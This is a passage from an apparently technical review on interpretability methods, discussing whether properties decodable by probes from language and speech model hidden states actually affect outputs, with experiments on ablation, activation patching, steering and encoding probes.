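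The edits also took place at different stages. The probes used states from the end of the second layer, after attention had already found the matching bracket, so removing depth or distance there is too late to disturb the search. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that determine the second layer's attention. The share of attention going to the top of the stack, normally about 98%, then fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They did not compare this with removing random directions, and they removed 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions, so part of the drop may be due to general damage. Still, it seems wrong to conclude that the model has no use for these directions.

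The top of the stack can be decoded from the final states with 100% accuracy. Removing it from those states had far less effect than blocking the attention that retrieves it. The same information can therefore matter much more at one stage than at another.

Blocking attention to a random bracket is a weak control, because that bracket received almost no attention to begin with. In a more specific experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored the original state at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention never corrected the answer, so the state there did not yet contain the type of the matching bracket. Restoring it afterwards always corrected the answer, but they point out that this is guaranteed because everything that follows depends on the restored state.

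### Emotion in speech

The bracket models are tiny, and their task needs only one piece of information at a time. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested five full-sized models that take audio as input and answer in text. The models had to say whether speakers in two collections of recordings sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The averages below cover all ten combinations of model and collection. The last column shows Phi-4-MM on the CREMA-D recordings, the combination with the largest gap between the last two rows.

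| Source of the prediction | Average accuracy | Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 47.4% | 27.9% |
| A linear rule fitted to the model's scores for the four options | 57.1% | 35.4% |
| A linear probe on the full hidden state | 75.2% | 72.2% |

On average, about 10 points of the gap between the models' answers and the probe come from poor use of the option scores. Some models favoured one option regardless of the recording, and correcting for this without labels improved the answers in all ten cases. The other 18 points reflect information that a probe could extract from the state but not from the option scores.

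To test whether that information affected the answer, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. At a middle layer, they replaced part of one recording's state with the corresponding part of the other's. They did this for three sets of four directions:

- Directions that the output layer uses to score the options. Replacing these changed 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more answers than replacing random directions.
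- Directions outside that set, chosen because they were informative about emotion. Replacing these changed at most 2.1 points more answers than random directions.
- Random directions outside that set, as a control.

Using only three of the emotion directions, a probe identified emotions in speakers it was not trained on with 48% to 95% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A good deal of information was therefore decodable but had little effect on the answers. Replacing the whole state confirmed that the later layers could respond to a change at that point.

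Even the small effects depended on the layer. In one model, replacing the emotion directions at layer 20 had as much effect as replacing the output directions there. Replacing the emotion directions shifted the option scores towards the donor's emotion, but usually not by enough to change which option scored highest. Counting only changed answers would make these directions look almost unused, so it is better to report the change in probabilities as well.

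### Features of a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B whose direction was already known to affect the model's answers. They asked which parts of that direction were responsible for the effect.

The model received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder split the model's hidden state into features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would alter the answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

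They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed on statements they had not used to choose the features.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% |

In the main experiment, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output by 24% in relative terms, while removing the shared features changed it by only 5%. So the features that most affected the probe were not the ones that most affected the answer.

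The separation is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The probe-only features still changed more than eight times as many answers as random ones. The shared features also had an advantage, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their expected effect on the answer. Part of the separation also came from ranking the probe's features by alignment alone. A feature can align closely with a probe but rarely be active, and removing such a feature does little. When they also took activity into account, the selected features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for alignment alone.

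### When an edit has no effect

A model may have a backup source for the property, so removing it from one place may not change the output. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small network to match a verb to its subject. When they blocked attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer, three copies fell to chance. The fourth also got some of the information through the first layer, and it failed only when they blocked both routes. A researcher can check for backups by editing all the likely places together, then training a new probe on later layers to see whether the property has returned. This check matters in a causal transformer because the next layer can retrieve a deleted property from earlier positions.

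The model may also encode the property nonlinearly. With the encrypted bit and its key, for example, the removal procedure would find no direction to remove, but a later layer could still combine the two and use the result. To check for this, one can train a nonlinear probe on the edited states, and replace the whole state with one from a donor that differs only in the property.

Sometimes an edit fails because the researcher chose the wrong direction. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that reasons in writing before each move in a grid world. Its hidden states near the end of a stretch of reasoning clearly indicated how decided it was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the full states of up to 12 tokens with those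 from another decision produced the donor's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. So these states contained something that affected the move, but the steering direction did not capture it. This may be partly because the decodable property was how decided the agent was, rather than what it had decided to do. Okcu and colleagues say explicitly that their null result does not show that the information is unused.

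Replacing the whole state is a useful check, but it proves less near the end of a model. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises about 97% of the time, while the model's own answers were right about half the time. Three tests of whether the model used a related direction gave different impressions:

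| Edit at layer 27 | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the direction | The difference between the model's predictions for paired questions shrank by 96% |
| Change the state's value along the direction | Accuracy rose by at most 2.5 points |
| Replace the whole state with a donor's | 57% of 42 wrong answers became right |

Removing a random direction had almost no effect on the difference between predictions, so the decoded direction does seem to matter to the output. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so replacing the whole state at layer 27 comes close to copying the donor's answer and is weak evidence of how the model would normally reach its own.

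A null result also needs evidence that the edit did what the researcher intended. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates gains and losses already settled from those still open. Steering along it did not reliably change how much the model chose to bet. But it also had little effect when they asked the model directly which kind of outcome a text described. The model chose "realized" (settled) for 14.0% of texts without steering and 19.8% with strong steering towards that answer. Because steering barely changed the model's answers about the property itself, its failure to change the bets is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use that property when betting.

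### When an edit has an effect

An edit can lower performance just by damaging the state. The usual control is to remove an equal number of random directions, which is a fair comparison only if it changes the state at least as much as the edit does. Removing random directions can do more harm than removing a probe's directions, as it did in the bracket models.

Comparing the edit with the removal of random directions doesn't show whether the edit also removed something correlated with the property. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed label back to BERT as an extra input and retrained the output layer. With 12 part-of-speech tags, word accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing tags could account for the damage. With dependency labels, it recovered only to 73.8%, which means the edit had removed other information too. This control somewhat overstates the recovery,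 since retraining with the labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

Predicting which way the output should change also helps. General damage should make answers worse or more random, while replacing a happy speaker's state with a sad one's should make the model answer "sad". In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. All the answers were still valid, so the edit had not simply damaged the model's ability to reply.

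A harder problem is that an edit can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 or +1 depending on the property, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on real text, but changing it would affect later layers. The property therefore has no effect on the model's output.

Now suppose a researcher replaces the component along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two numbers equally. The original state is (−1, 0) and the donor's is (1, 0):

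| What the researcher replaces | New state | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | No |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal component | (0, 1) | Yes |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | No |

A probe can decode the property perfectly from the diagonal component, and replacing that component changes the output. Both results are correct, but the model never uses the property on real text, where the value that the edit set to 1 is always 0.

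Replacing the whole state helps reveal when a partial replacement has created an abnormal state, because the model really produces the donor's complete state. If replacing part of the state has a larger effect than replacing all of it, the partly replaced state is probably abnormal. A researcher can also check whether the edited values fall within the range found on real text. Nothing keeps edits that follow a probe's gradient within that range, so the same caution applies to them, including those that changed GPT-2's reading of an ambiguous sentence.

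### How much of a hidden state a property explains

Removing a property is more likely to cause general damage if it accounts for a large part of the hidden state. A probe's accuracy does not measure this. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe takes known properties of the input and predicts the hidden state, using linear regression. Its error is the share of the state's variation that the properties leave unexplained:

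unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total squared variation

They leave out one group of properties at a time, refit the regression and see how much the error rises. Suppose all the properties together leave 60% of the variation unexplained, and this rises to 62% without the speaker's identity and 75% without acoustics. Then 2% of the variation is explained only by speaker identity, and 15% only by acoustics.

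In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But speaker identity explained less of the hidden states than either phonetic or acoustic properties did. After the model was fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the other listed properties explained little of the upper layers' hidden states, but an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers better than chance.

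Like conditional probing, the encoding probe can separate properties that tend to occur together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In BERT, word meanings explained more of the hidden states than syntax did, but leaving out syntax still increased the error. The size of each contribution depends on which properties the researcher includes and how detailed each group is.

Shen and colleagues stress that the method does not test cause and effect. A property could explain only 1% of a state's variation and still determine the output if later layers depend only on that 1%.

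Their syntax properties include the number of words in the sentence and the depth of the whole tree. This is reasonable for the bidirectional models they studied, but a causal transformer's state at "man" in "The old man the boat" cannot contain either. Such properties could still help predict the state, because the ending of a sentence is correlated with its beginning. A researcher might then credit the model with information about the future that it does not have, unless every property is computed from the prefix alone.
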